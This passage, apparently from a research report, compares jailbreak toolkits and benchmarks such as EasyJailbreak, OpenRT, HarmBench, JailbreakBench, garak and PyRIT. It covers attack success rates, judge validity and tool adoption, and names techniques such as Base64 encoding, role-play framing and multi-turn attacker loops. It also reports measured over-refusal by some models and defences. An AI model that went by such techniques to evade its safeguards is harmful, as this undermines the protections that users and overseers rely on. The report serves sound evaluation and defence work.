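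Jailbreak Foundry provides some direct evidence of how implementation affects ReNeLLM's success rate. Fang and colleagues rebuilt ReNeLLM six times from the same paper and reference code, changing or removing one of the AI agents that wrote and checked the module. Success rates ranged from 54% to 72.4%, though some of that spread could be chance because each test used only about 50 requests. Even the lowest result was 16 points above EasyJailbreak's, so the differences between these six versions don't fully account for the gap.

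Toolkits still report different success rates on newer models. On GPT-5.1, DeepInception and TAP never succeeded in Jailbreak Foundry's common test, but in OpenRT, Wang and colleagues measured 19% for DeepInception and 23.5% for TAP. The two toolkits used different requests and judges, but a developer who saw only Jailbreak Foundry's results might wrongly conclude that GPT-5.1 was immune to both attacks.

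### AutoDAN-Turbo in OpenRT

A faulty port of an attack, one that doesn't work like the original, is easiest to detect when it fails on models that other attacks break easily. AutoDAN-Turbo's results in OpenRT show this pattern. It scored high on Mistral Large 3 but averaged 5% on the other models. On DeepSeek-R1, it succeeded on 0.5% of requests, compared with 97% for GPTFuzzer and 99% for the fixed DeepInception template.

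OpenRT also includes AutoDAN-R, an extension of AutoDAN-Turbo that uses more computation to search for a good prompt. It averaged 87% over all 20 models and reached 100% on DeepSeek-R1. The extension alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. In *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025), the paper that introduced AutoDAN-R, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 67.8% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Generating eight candidate prompts and keeping the best raised this by less than 12 points, to 79.4%.

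A small query budget is another possible explanation, since AutoDAN-Turbo did poorly with ten queries in its creators' own tests. But their lowest result was 6.2%, on a Llama 2 model, while OpenRT recorded exactly zero on six models. Those zeros could come from repeated crashes, which OpenRT counts as failed attacks, or from unreadable output by the attacker model. On GPT-5.2, however, the attack used at least 1.6 million tokens and succeeded 21.5% of the time, so it was at least partly working there.

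A fault in the port seems the most likely explanation, but the published tables aren't enough to confirm it. Running the original code on a model such as DeepSeek-R1 with the same number of queries would test this directly.

### Whether rankings survive

Two toolkits could report different success rates and still agree on which attacks are strongest. Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement:

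$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attacks and $d_i$ is the difference between an attack's positions in the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no overall relationship and −1 means the reverse order. For the ten attacks on Vicuna-7B, the results are:

| Toolkits | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| EasyJailbreak and AISafetyLab | 0.39 |
| EasyJailbreak and TeleAI-Safety | 0.15 |
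| AISafetyLab and TeleAI-Safety | 0.66 |

JailBroken ties for first place in EasyJailbreak but comes ninth in TeleAI-Safety, while DeepInception moves from ninth to third. Using TeleAI-Safety's GPT-4 scores barely changes the correlation between the two toolkits, which is then 0.14. Ten attacks are too few for a precise estimate, and TeleAI-Safety's AutoDAN score is suspect because all 19 judges gave the attack nearly 50%. Still, these results give little reason to trust a detailed ranking. The most consistent finding is that ICA and Cipher were among the three weakest attacks in every test.

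The ranking also depends on the target model. An attack that comes first on one model may be nearly useless on another, even with the same code and judge. Fang and colleagues found that attacks which write the request as code, a database query or an equation had an average success rate of 65.2% on GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. The success rate of one version of JAIL-CON ranged from 0% on GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on Qwen3-14B.

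Large differences between models seem somewhat more consistent across toolkits. PandaGuard and TeleAI-Safety both found Claude 3.5 much harder to break than DeepSeek-R1. OpenRT didn't test Claude 3.5, but DeepSeek-R1 had the second-highest average success rate among its 20 models. DeepSeek-R1's average still ranged from just over 20% in PandaGuard to 50% in TeleAI-Safety and 72% in OpenRT.

Smaller differences are much less reliable, and the order of two models can reverse between closely related attacks. In TeleAI-Safety, PAIR succeeded on 14% of requests to GPT-5 and 52% of requests to OpenAI's o1, while TAP succeeded on 56% and 10%, respectively. Which model appears much safer therefore depends on which of the two attacks a user tests.

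### What makes two success rates comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* sets out two conditions that together justify comparing success rates: the underlying quantities must be meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure the quantity it is supposed to measure (measurement validity).

The researchers explain the first condition with an example from medicine. Nobody would compare the three-year survival rate under an old treatment with the two-year rate under a new one, however many patients took part. Comparing one attack's success rate on a single attempt with another's best result from 25 attempts is a similar mistake. Confidence intervals and significance tests don't fix it, because they account only for random variation.

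The researchers define what a success rate measures using a threat model and a rule for combining attempts. The threat model specifies what counts as success, the distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and knowledge of the target. In practice, the judge and the request file only approximate the definition of success and the wider set of requests.

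Two toolkits can report different success rates because a judge is inaccurate or because they define success differently, and these problems look alike in a results table. If the toolkits share a definition but one uses an inaccurate judge, the problem is measurement error, and better labels or a correction for the judge's errors may help. If one toolkit counts any compliance as a success and the other requires useful instructions, they are measuring different things, and even perfect judges would give different rates.

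The conditions don't require every attack to use the same number of queries. A company might want to know which attack works best with 20 queries, while a government laboratory might want to know the worst a patient attacker could do. Both questions are reasonable, but they can produce different rankings. A researcher should choose the question first, then give each attack the resources that question allows.

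It would be fairly easy to compare the toolkits fairly for JailBroken on Vicuna-7B. A researcher could run the EasyJailbreak and AISafetyLab versions on the same requests, with the same system prompt and answer length, and have one judge score each disguise separately. If the success rates for each disguise matched, the original gap probably came from the requests, the judge or the way the toolkits combined attempts. If they differed, the researcher could then compare the prompts the two versions produced.

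## How HarmBench, JailbreakBench, garak and PyRIT differ from EasyJailbreak

EasyJailbreak's users choose the requests, the target and the judge, so two people can run the same recipe and get success rates that can't be compared. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are benchmarks that standardize most of these choices. garak and PyRIT are security tools for people who need to find weaknesses in one system and may not care how it ranks against others.

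### HarmBench's requests and three-step test

Mazeika and colleagues based HarmBench on 510 harmful requests. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then hand-wrote requests for behaviour that would break laws or widely held norms. Each request has one of seven topics, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and one of four formats.

| Format | Requests | What the target receives |
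|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | A self-contained request |
| Copyright | 100 | A request for copyrighted content |
| Contextual | 100 | A request and a background text that it refers to |
| Multimodal | 110 | A request and an image |

The contextual requests ask for help that a search engine can't easily give. The person who found answers on Google for half of a sample from AdvBench found none for 20 contextual requests. Attacks also succeeded considerably more often on contextual requests than on other kinds, so a test without them would make models look safer than they are. The group removed or rewrote requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. An encryption function, for example, is as useful for security software as for ransomware.

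A HarmBench run has three separate steps:

1. The attack turns each request into one or more prompts.
2. The target answers each prompt, with a limit of 512 tokens. It always picks the most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness.
3. A classifier compares each answer with the original request and returns a success or a failure.

Because the steps are separate, a researcher can send the same prompts to another model or score the same answers with another judge. The group set the 512-token limit because it found that answer length could greatly change a success rate.

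The classifier is Llama 2 13B, which the group fine-tuned for this job. For copyright requests, a program instead compares hashes, which are digital fingerprints of a text, so the group could publish the test without publishing the protected works.

HarmBench counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if it did it badly, so malicious code that doesn't run still counts. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety from its ability, since otherwise a weak model would look safe because it was incompetent. As a result, a HarmBench score measures willingness to help, but not how much an attacker would gain. StrongREJECT and JailMeter, which check whether answers are useful, were designed to measure that gain.

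The group also took precautions against attacks that exploit the judge. It tested candidate classifiers on three tricky kinds of answer: a refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and a harmful answer to a different request. Many of the judges used in earlier papers did poorly on these. HarmBench also reserves 410 requests for final tests, on which its rules forbid tuning an attack or a defence, and leaves 100 for development. Center for AI Safety's *Classifiers for red teaming evaluation in HarmBench*, the download page for the judges, offers a separate classifier for development, so an attack can use one judge during its search and be scored by another at the end. EasyJailbreak's users can arrange this too, and Zhou and colleagues rescored their own results with a single judge, but the toolkit doesn't require it.

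### What HarmBench found

HarmBench's first experiment covered 18 attacks (15 text and three image, if plain requests count only as a baseline) and 33 models (24 open and nine closed). Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack.

Mazeika and colleagues compared six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found no correlation between size and resistance within a family, but large differences between families, and concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. In PandaGuard's later test, larger models tended to resist better than smaller ones of the same generation, so the conclusion may not hold for newer models.

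The group also used an attack to train a defence. The method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), repeatedly improves a pool of GCG prompts against a model and trains the model to refuse them. Two of its training terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

where $f_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a phrase of agreement $t$ after the attack prompt $x$, and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed refusal. If the model would agree with probability 0.9, the first term is 2.3. At a probability of 0.1, it is only 0.11. Training lowers both terms, so the model becomes less likely to agree and more likely to refuse. A third term, based on ordinary conversations, helps to keep the model useful.

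GCG needs about 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model of this size on an A100, a high-end graphics processor. R2D2 therefore keeps 180 prompts between training steps and improves eight of them slightly at each step. Its 500 training steps took 16 hours on eight A100s. Building eight new prompts at every step would have taken about a week on the same hardware.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the trained model, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, whose readable prompts are very different from GCG's suffixes. On MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, the model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a standard version of the Mistral model it was built on. R2D2 is good evidence that attack code can help defenders, but a model trained against one attack can still be vulnerable to others.

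HarmBench remains available but no longer seems to be maintained. SourcePulse's *HarmBench by centerforaisafety* dates the last code change to about a year before May 2026. *Expanding HarmBench* (2025), a forum post by newcomers hoping to extend the benchmark, reports that a contact at the Center for AI Safety had no follow-up planned. HarmBench's requests have remained more useful than its list of attacks, and OpenRT used 200 of the requests to test models released in late 2025.

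### JailbreakBench's paired requests and stored prompts

Chao and colleagues standardised the requests, the target's settings, the judge and the defences in JailbreakBench, but deliberately not the attack code. They expected attackers to adapt their methods to each defence, which a fixed implementation would prevent. Researchers can run an attack with any software, including EasyJailbreak, and submit the resulting prompts to JailbreakBench.

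JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Of these, 55 are original, 18 come from AdvBench, and 27 come from HarmBench and a related competition. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and the harmless one asks for descriptions of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A defence that blocks every mention of charity fraud would stop the harmful request but also wrongly refuse the harmless one.

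Without any defence, Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Llama-2 refused more than 60%, so some of Llama-2's strong resistance to attacks probably came from a general tendency to refuse. JailbreakBench flags a defence only if the model refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. This limit is very loose, since a model that refused 85% of them would still pass.

Each submission to JailbreakBench must state a threat model, meaning what the attacker knows and may do. The main options are white-box, black-box and transfer. Attackers may not change the target's system prompt or write the start of its answer, which rules out Prefill, one of the attacks in OpenRT. The standard targets are Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from late 2023 and early 2024. By default, answers are limited to 150 tokens and the temperature is zero.

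To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates on 300 examples labelled by three experts: 200 jailbreak prompts with their answers and 100 harmless examples from XSTest. Llama-3-70B with custom instructions agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed 90.3% of the time. The group picked Llama because its weights are public and a company can't change them without warning. HarmBench's classifier agreed only 78.3% of the time, largely because it wrongly flagged many of the XSTest examples. Attackers are not allowed to use the chosen judge while they develop their prompts.

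JailbreakBench stores each submission's prompts, answers and judge's verdicts, along with the attack's settings and number of queries. Other researchers can load these records with a line of code and rescore them. A public leaderboard lists the results. The original paper reports results for four attacks.

| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average queries on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
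| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% | 34 |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% | 256,000 |
| AIM template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% | 2 |

GCG needed thousands of times as many queries as PAIR, a difference that success rates don't show. The figure of two queries for random search understates the total, because it excludes those used to write the template and find a good starting suffix.

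The 3% that Chao and colleagues report for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat is far below the 31.8% that Mazeika and colleagues measured with HarmBench. Both groups fixed their conditions carefully but differently, so their scores are comparable only with others from the same benchmark. Chao and colleagues attribute their generally lower GCG results to harder requests and a stricter judge, and the shorter answers could also have contributed.

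### Testing defences with JailbreakBench

JailbreakBench includes five defences that work while a model is in use. Users can attach any of them to a model with a line of code, a feature EasyJailbreak doesn't offer. On GPT-4, SmoothLLM, which queries the model with several altered copies of a prompt, reduced the success rate of the random search attack from 78% to 56%. A perplexity filter reduced it to 70%, and Erase-and-Check to 10%.

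These tests reused prompts that the attacks had found on the undefended models. Chao and colleagues note that these results are only a lower bound on the risk, since an attacker who knows about a defence can search for prompts that get past it. The rankings are most useful once somebody has submitted attacks designed for each defence.

The results for Erase-and-Check also show why one test of harmless requests isn't enough. In JailbreakBench, none of the defences substantially increased refusals on Vicuna or Llama-2. In the AISafetyLab experiment, however, Erase-and-Check refused nearly every XSTest question. The two groups used different questions and may have used different settings. A company considering this defence would have to test it on its own customers' questions.

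Chao and colleagues planned to update JailbreakBench periodically, but development appears to have stopped. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the latest code change as 4 April 2025, and in February 2026, SourcePulse's *jailbreakbench by JailbreakBench* described the project as inactive. The paired requests are still useful, but the standard targets are long out of date.

### garak's broad scan

garak stands for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, compare it to Nmap, a program that sends data packets to the computers on a network and analyses the replies to find out what is running there. garak does much the same with prompts and answers. The project has since moved to NVIDIA, which still develops it and had reached version 0.18.0 by December 2026.

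Jailbreaks are only one of the weaknesses garak tests for. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the current version has more than 190 probes, or tests. Some check whether a model invents software packages, repeats its training data or reveals its system prompt. Others test for prompt injection, in which text from an outside source contains instructions that the model wrongly follows. The jailbreak probes include old role-play templates and an implementation of TAP.

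The names of garak's main parts can mislead a reader who knows EasyJailbreak. A generator is the connection to the system under test, not a model that writes attacks. That system can be a bare model, a web service or a complete application with its filters and tools. A probe supplies the prompts, and an optional buff alters them, for instance by paraphrasing or translating. A detector checks each answer for one kind of failure. The evaluator turns the detectors' findings into overall scores, whereas EasyJailbreak's evaluator judges individual answers.

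In garak, a harness manages the run. The user names a target, and by default garak tries every active probe on it. According to garak's reference guide, the default harness reads from each probe which detectors to apply. People who want to choose the combinations themselves can use another harness, called "probes x detectors" in garak's *Managing it*. After the run, the user gets a line of results for each probe and detector, a full record of the run, and a separate log of the attempts that exposed a weakness.

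Unlike an attack success rate, a garak score rises as fewer attacks succeed, so 840/840 means that all 840 answers were acceptable. garak collects five answers to each prompt by default, so 840 answers would come from 168 prompts. If every prompt produced one bad answer in five, garak would report 672/840, a failure rate of 20%, even though an attacker who tried each prompt five times would have succeeded with all of them.

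A model can also score well because it lacks ability. In an example from NVIDIA's page, an old version of GPT-3 failed only two kinds of encoding test, while the newer ChatGPT was much more vulnerable, probably because it could decode more of the messages. HarmBench's rule about attempted compliance wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a model that can't read a request can't try to fulfil it.

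garak requires less work from the user than EasyJailbreak does, but it offers fewer choices within each test. The user picks a probe as a package of prompts and recommended detectors, and only needs to write code to add a new one. Tags link the probes to lists of known risks, such as the OWASP list for language models, so a security team can run every test for a given risk. garak doesn't define a fixed set of requests for comparing models, and because the collection of probes keeps growing, default scans from different versions may cover different things.

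### PyRIT's parts for human testers

Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, in February 2024, the same month as HarmBench. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems, developed it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team's account of that work, says PyRIT let the team move from fully manual probing to testing with automated support. Running many tests also helped the team estimate how often a failure occurs, which a single conversation can't show.

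PyRIT's terminology has changed, so older tutorials can be confusing. In January 2025, Microsoft's documentation called the part that runs an attack an "orchestrator". The developers then rewrote much of the software for version 0.10, and the documentation now calls this part an "attack". Version 1.0 came out in July 2026, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. The current version, as of December, is 1.2.1.

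Microsoft's guide from May 2026, shortly before version 1.0, compares the parts to Lego bricks:

- A dataset supplies harmful requests, templates or images.
- A converter changes a prompt, for example by rephrasing it, putting it into a Word document or laying it over an image. Users can apply several in a row.
- A target receives the prompt. It is usually a model, but it can be a file store whose contents another system will read later.
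- A scorer checks the result, such as whether a filter blocked the prompt or whether the attack achieved its aim.
- An attack connects these parts and decides what to do next.
- Memory keeps the conversations, scores and results in a database.

PyRIT's memory lets it continue a conversation with the target, which EasyJailbreak doesn't support. In the simplest attack of this kind, as Microsoft describes it, an attacker model writes a message, the target answers and a scorer judges the progress. This repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a turn limit. PyRIT looks up the earlier messages each time so that the target receives the whole conversation.

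Version 0.10 also separated the objective from the prompt. Older versions used the same kind of record for both. Microsoft's *Releases* gives the example of someone whose objective is to get an offensive joke and whose prompt is a story about a late grandmother who used to tell such jokes. Separating the two lets a scorer compare the answer with the objective.

PyRIT's closest equivalent to an EasyJailbreak recipe is a technique, which packages an attack with its settings, converters and opening messages, but not its objective. Microsoft's *Attack Techniques*, from June 2026, lists 11 techniques, including PAIR and TAP, and ten of them need an attacker model. Four techniques use the same basic attack, which sends a prompt, and differ only in their starting material. The catalogue labels PAIR as multi-turn, using the term as loosely as the OpenRT paper's introduction does.

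For an automatic scan, Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* requires a target, a configuration and a scenario. A scenario bundles techniques, requests and scorers, and one of them reproduces garak's encoding tests. Microsoft's *PyRIT* also offers a browser interface, CoPyRIT, where testers can explore a system by hand and review the results. Programmers can also combine PyRIT's components in Python.

PyRIT's hands-on option reflects its origins. The Talk Python podcast interview *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* introduces Roman Lutz as an engineer who tries to remove the tedious parts of the team's work. A tester might use PyRIT to send a request in 20 forms, notice that one answer reveals an internal instruction, and then explore that answer by hand. An automatic attack that checks only for the original objective could easily miss the revealed instruction.

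PyRIT still leaves a lot for the user to decide. In *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, a post on a Microsoft blog, vsriramdas (2026) counts more than 53 datasets, more than 70 converters and six attack strategies, but warns that PyRIT provides buildingblocks rather than a finished testing process. vsriramdas then adds rules that stop a software release when a scan finds too many problems. Rubinlake points out that PyRIT's memory can contain harmful answers and leaked data, so a company has to protect the test records as well as the system under test.

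### The nearest equivalents to EasyJailbreak's components

All four tools have a judge, but none has a general-purpose Selector or Constraint. "None shared" in this table means an individual attack may perform that function in its own code, but users can't move that part to another attack.

| EasyJailbreak | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector: chooses prompts | None shared; TAP has its own | None | None shared; TAP has its own | None shared; TAP has its own |
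| Mutator: changes prompts | None shared; each attack writes its own prompts | None; users submit finished prompts | Buffs | Converters |
| Constraint: discards prompts | None shared; TAP has its own | None | None shared; TAP has its own | None shared; TAP has its own |
| Evaluator: judges answers | Trained classifier or hash comparison | Llama-3-70B with fixed instructions | Detectors | Scorers |

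Garak's buffs and PyRIT's converters do only part of what a Mutator does in EasyJailbreak. They suit changes such as translation or encoding, which don't depend on the results of earlier attempts. In EasyJailbreak, a Mutator also makes PAIR's revisions after each failed attempt, while PyRIT makes those revisions part of the attack.

EasyJailbreak and JailbreakBench both include a perplexity filter, which can serve the attacker as a Constraint in EasyJailbreak and protect the target as a defence in JailbreakBench.

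EasyJailbreak is therefore the only one of the five that lets a researcher reuse one attack's selection rule in another. The practical advantage is smaller than it looks in the table, because few of EasyJailbreak's own recipes use a Selector or a Constraint.

### One request in all five tools

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model will answer [REQUEST] when it arrives in Base64.

In EasyJailbreak, the researcher loads [REQUEST] as a query and chooses a Base64 Mutator and an Evaluator. The attack has only one prompt, so the researcher doesn't need to select among prompts. Leaving out the perplexity filter avoids the risk that it discards the encoded text. The run produces a verdict of success or failure, along with a log of the exchange.

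None of HarmBench's 18 attacks is a plain encoding, so the researcher has to add one first. HarmBench then produces the encoded prompt, collects an answer of up to 512 tokens and passes the answer and the original [REQUEST] to the classifier. The score is comparable with published ones only if the researcher runs the whole official set of requests.

To use JailbreakBench, the researcher encodes [REQUEST] with other software and submits the result as a finished prompt. The benchmark collects an answer of up to 150 tokens, evaluates it with its Llama judge and stores the record. As with HarmBench, a leaderboard entry must include prompts for the official requests.

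garak already has a group of encoding probes. They come with their own prompts, however, so testing this exact [REQUEST] would probably mean writing a small new probe. garak would then collect five answers and report how many were acceptable.

In PyRIT, [REQUEST] is the objective. The researcher adds a Base64 converter to the basic attack and chooses a scorer. PyRIT sends the prompt, scores the answer and saves both. If the target decodes the message but does not readily comply, the researcher can continue the conversation by hand.

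Suppose that the target always explains what Base64 is for its first 200 tokens before complying. HarmBench would probably record a success. JailbreakBench would probably record the same behaviour as a failure, because its default limit cuts off the answer during the explanation. garak would report 0/5 if its detector recognised the compliance. EasyJailbreak and PyRIT could give either result, depending on the judge and answer length the researcher chose.

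### Choosing between them

EasyJailbreak is the best of the five for researchers who want to build a new text attack and experiment with its selection rule or filter. PyRIT is a better starting point for an attack that uses images or a long conversation. PyRIT is also under active development, while EasyJailbreak no longer seems to be.

HarmBench is the best choice for comparing models because it has a large set of requests and a fixed procedure. Researchers should add recent attacks, though, because a new model that resists its 18 methods, all from 2024 or earlier, may still fail against newer ones. They should also be careful with its classifier, which has had mixed results on answers from other sources.

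JailbreakBench has the most suitable rules for comparing defences because it pairs harmful requests with harmless ones and encourages attacks that adapt to each defence. AISafetyLab and TeleAI-Safety offer many more defences, so it would make sense to test the defences from one of those toolkits on JailbreakBench's paired requests.

A company checking a deployed application could start with garak, which tests for many kinds of failure with little preparation, and then use PyRIT to investigate the weak points. Both can connect to a complete application, so the test includes its filters and other software as well as the model. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) objects that operators have to configure and run such tools themselves, and presents an AI agent that does this from plain-language instructions. The agent is available through software from the security company Dreadnode,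 so the paper has an interest in the comparison, but the objection is fair, particularly for PyRIT. Someone still has to decide which failures matter for the application, and a bank's customer service bot and a coding assistant would need quite different tests.

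## Who uses these tools

garak and PyRIT are far more popular on GitHub than the research tools. A star on GitHub is a public bookmark, and a fork is a copy of the code in someone else's account. The table compares the five older tools in late summer 2025, when the software index Ecosyste.ms recorded three of them within a few weeks of one another.

| Tool | Stars, late summer 2025 | Forks | Source | Latest star count |
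|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | about 5,400 | – | Estimate | about 10,000 (November 2026) |
| PyRIT | 2,851 | 552 | Ecosyste.ms | 3,546 (April 2026) |
| EasyJailbreak | 699 | 61 | Ecosyste.ms | 749 (November 2025) |
| HarmBench | about 660 | – | Estimate | 964 (May 2026) |
| JailbreakBench | 394 | 42 | Ecosyste.ms | 394 (August 2025) |

The two estimates assume steady growth between an earlier and a later count. garak had 4,420 stars in May 2025 (Ecosyste.ms) and 6,938 in February 2026 (a profile of *garak* on a security website). HarmBench had 239 stars in August 2024 (Ecosyste.ms) and 964 in May 2026 (SourcePulse). The other recent counts come from Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak*, PT-Edge and SourcePulse's *EasyJailbreak by EasyJailbreak*.

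EasyJailbreak and HarmBench had about the same number of stars in 2025, although researchers have made far more documented use of HarmBench. Stars mostly measure attention. Several of the social media posts about garak that Trendshift collected are lists of security tools for readers to save, and some also include PyRIT. Promptbeat, a new red-teaming toolkit, had 324 stars two weeks after its creation, according to SourcePulse's *promptbeat by tophant-ai*. That is nearly half as many as EasyJailbreak had collected in 19 months.

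Projects also keep gaining GitHub stars after development stops. EasyJailbreak gained 26 stars in the 30 days before SourcePulse's count, seven months after its last code change. HarmBench gained 28 in a similar period, about a year after its last code change.

Forks are slightly better evidence of use than stars, because outside developers usually fork a project before proposing changes to it. PyRIT had 19 forks per 100 stars and EasyJailbreak had nine. People also fork code to repair it. Ecosyste.ms lists a copy of HarmBench that an organisation called AlignmentResearch made "for getting R2D2 working" (R2D2 is HarmBench's training defence). That copy has no stars, but it is better evidence of use than most stars are.

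Download counts can be badly wrong. PT-Edge lists PyRIT as having no package and zero monthly downloads, although Microsoft distributes a package through PyPI. Even an accurate count would include automated reinstalls and leave out anyone who copied the code from GitHub.

Citations measure something different from stars. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and false statements by models. It found a correlation of only 0.47 between the rate at which a benchmark gained stars and the rate at which it gained citations.

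### Citing, listing, borrowing and running

Researchers who cite a tool may know of it without having used it. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes EasyJailbreak, HarmBench and JailbreakBench in its section on toolkits. *Paper2Skill* discusses the same three as related work, and *SoK* (2025), another survey, cites PandaGuard alongside HarmBench and PyRIT.

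Some researchers cite existing benchmarks but build their own tests. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, cited HarmBench and JailbreakBench but tested seven models with their own 250 prompts and their own judges. One judge was a text rule that recognised refusals only if they used straight apostrophes. It counted at least 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks, 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B. The attack success rate under this rule was 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.8% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.4% and 17.2% according to a second judge, a prompted model. Niloy and Rahaman reported the fault themselves, though HarmBench's classifier would have avoided it.

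Wang and colleagues listed EasyJailbreak, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and PyRIT as rivals. This shows slightly more engagement, since someone has to assess each tool's features, but a team can fill in a comparison table from the tools' papers without installing anything.

Borrowing between projects is easier to verify. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) uses HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT to test diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several steps instead of writing it strictly from left to right. *HarmURLBench* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) pairs HarmBench's requests with web pages to study how web search affects an AI agent's safety. Toolkits also borrow from one another. For example, TeleAI-Safety took two of its judges from AISafetyLab.

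*JailbreakSkill* (2026), a paper on a new attack system, is the clearest case of researchers using a Chinese toolkit, as it runs all its baselines through OpenRT. The researchers allowed each method 30 calls to the target model per request and stopped at the first success. They used the small model Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker wherever a baseline needed one. OpenRT saved them from rebuilding each attack, but they still chose their own settings. For example, they ran TAP with a width of three prompts for ten rounds, so their TAP results aren't directly comparable with results from OpenRT's defaults. They also used OpenRT's AutoDAN-Turbo, whose results in the original OpenRT experiment suggest a fault. The *MAGIC* paper and the 2026 paper on representational alignment also ran OpenRT's attacks, so at least three papers used the toolkit within a year of its release.

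garak has documented users as well. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) lists version 0.13.0 among its software. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) compares its own method with garak, using 11 of garak's 33 categories of probes because the others concern jailbreaks or fall outside the comparison. People therefore use garak for work that has nothing to do with jailbreaking, and its popularity overstates the demand for jailbreak tests.

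EasyJailbreak's use is less well documented. The main signs of it are three outside contributions listed by Safety CLI and two new issue reports in the 30 days before SourcePulse's November 2025 snapshot. Some people were evidently still trying to run the software, but these records don't show why. Researchers can also use a toolkit's version of PAIR or GCG and cite only the original attack, so documented use is probably lower than actual use.

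### Companies and government testers

Microsoft is the best-documented user of PyRIT, which its AI Red Team built. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, is one of the guests in the Talk Python interview. The team tests high-risk AI models, systems and features across the company for dangers ranging from ordinary security flaws to help with chemical or biological weapons. AppSec Santa, a guide to security software, traces PyRIT's design to the team's work on products such as Bing Chat and Copilot.

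garak has spread further into other software. According to Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar*, NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor, a product in early access, runs garak's probes and detectors. The *garak* website advertises that many companies have built successful products on the tool. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, publishes an article and a video on testing models with garak. This is good evidence that Red Hat recommends garak to developers, though not that it tests its own products that way.

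*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* names PyRIT, garak, Promptfoo and Meta's Purple Llama CyberSecEval, none of them Chinese, as the most widely adopted frameworks for automated red teaming. Promptbeat is built on Promptfoo, which runs tests that users write in a settings file.

It is harder to establish whether model developers use the research tools. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a cybersecurity model, cites HarmBench, but the citation alone isn't evidence that the developer ran HarmBench's attacks.

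Tests of the most capable models can rely on attacks that no public toolkit contains. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from academic papers, expert testers at the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, and Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked safeguards in real use. Public toolkits mainly collect published attacks, which developers have had time to study and train against. The study had little need for EasyJailbreak's search features because all 28 jailbreaks were fixed templates, 19 of them combined with a cipher.

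### Chinese and Western use

In the sources for this report, Chinese public bodies appear mainly as developers of these toolkits, including PandaGuard, TeleAI-Safety and OpenRT. TeleAI-Safety's risk categories are based partly on a Chinese national standard, but this doesn't show that Chinese regulators use the toolkit to check models.

All four later Chinese toolkits took test requests from one or both of two Western benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Promptbeat may be a commercial example of the same reliance on Western work. It is built on an American tool, although several Chinese ones were available, and its GitHub account, tophant-ai, appears to belong to the Shanghai security company Tophant.

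Western use of the Chinese toolkits seems to consist mostly of citations. However, comparing their use with that of Western tools through English-language papers and software indexes favours the Western tools, because these sources would miss a Chinese company that runs EasyJailbreak internally. EasyJailbreak did support such users by connecting to the Chinese chatbots Kimi and Wenxin Yiyan, as well as to OpenAI's models and open models from Hugging Face.

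### Why garak and PyRIT pulled ahead

Both security tools have large companies behind them, and their maintenance records show it.

| Tool | Main maintainer | Licence | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 45 merged contributions, 17 September to 16 November 2026 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | Version 1.2.1 current in December 2026 |
| HarmBench | Center for AI Safety | MIT | Last code change around May 2025 |
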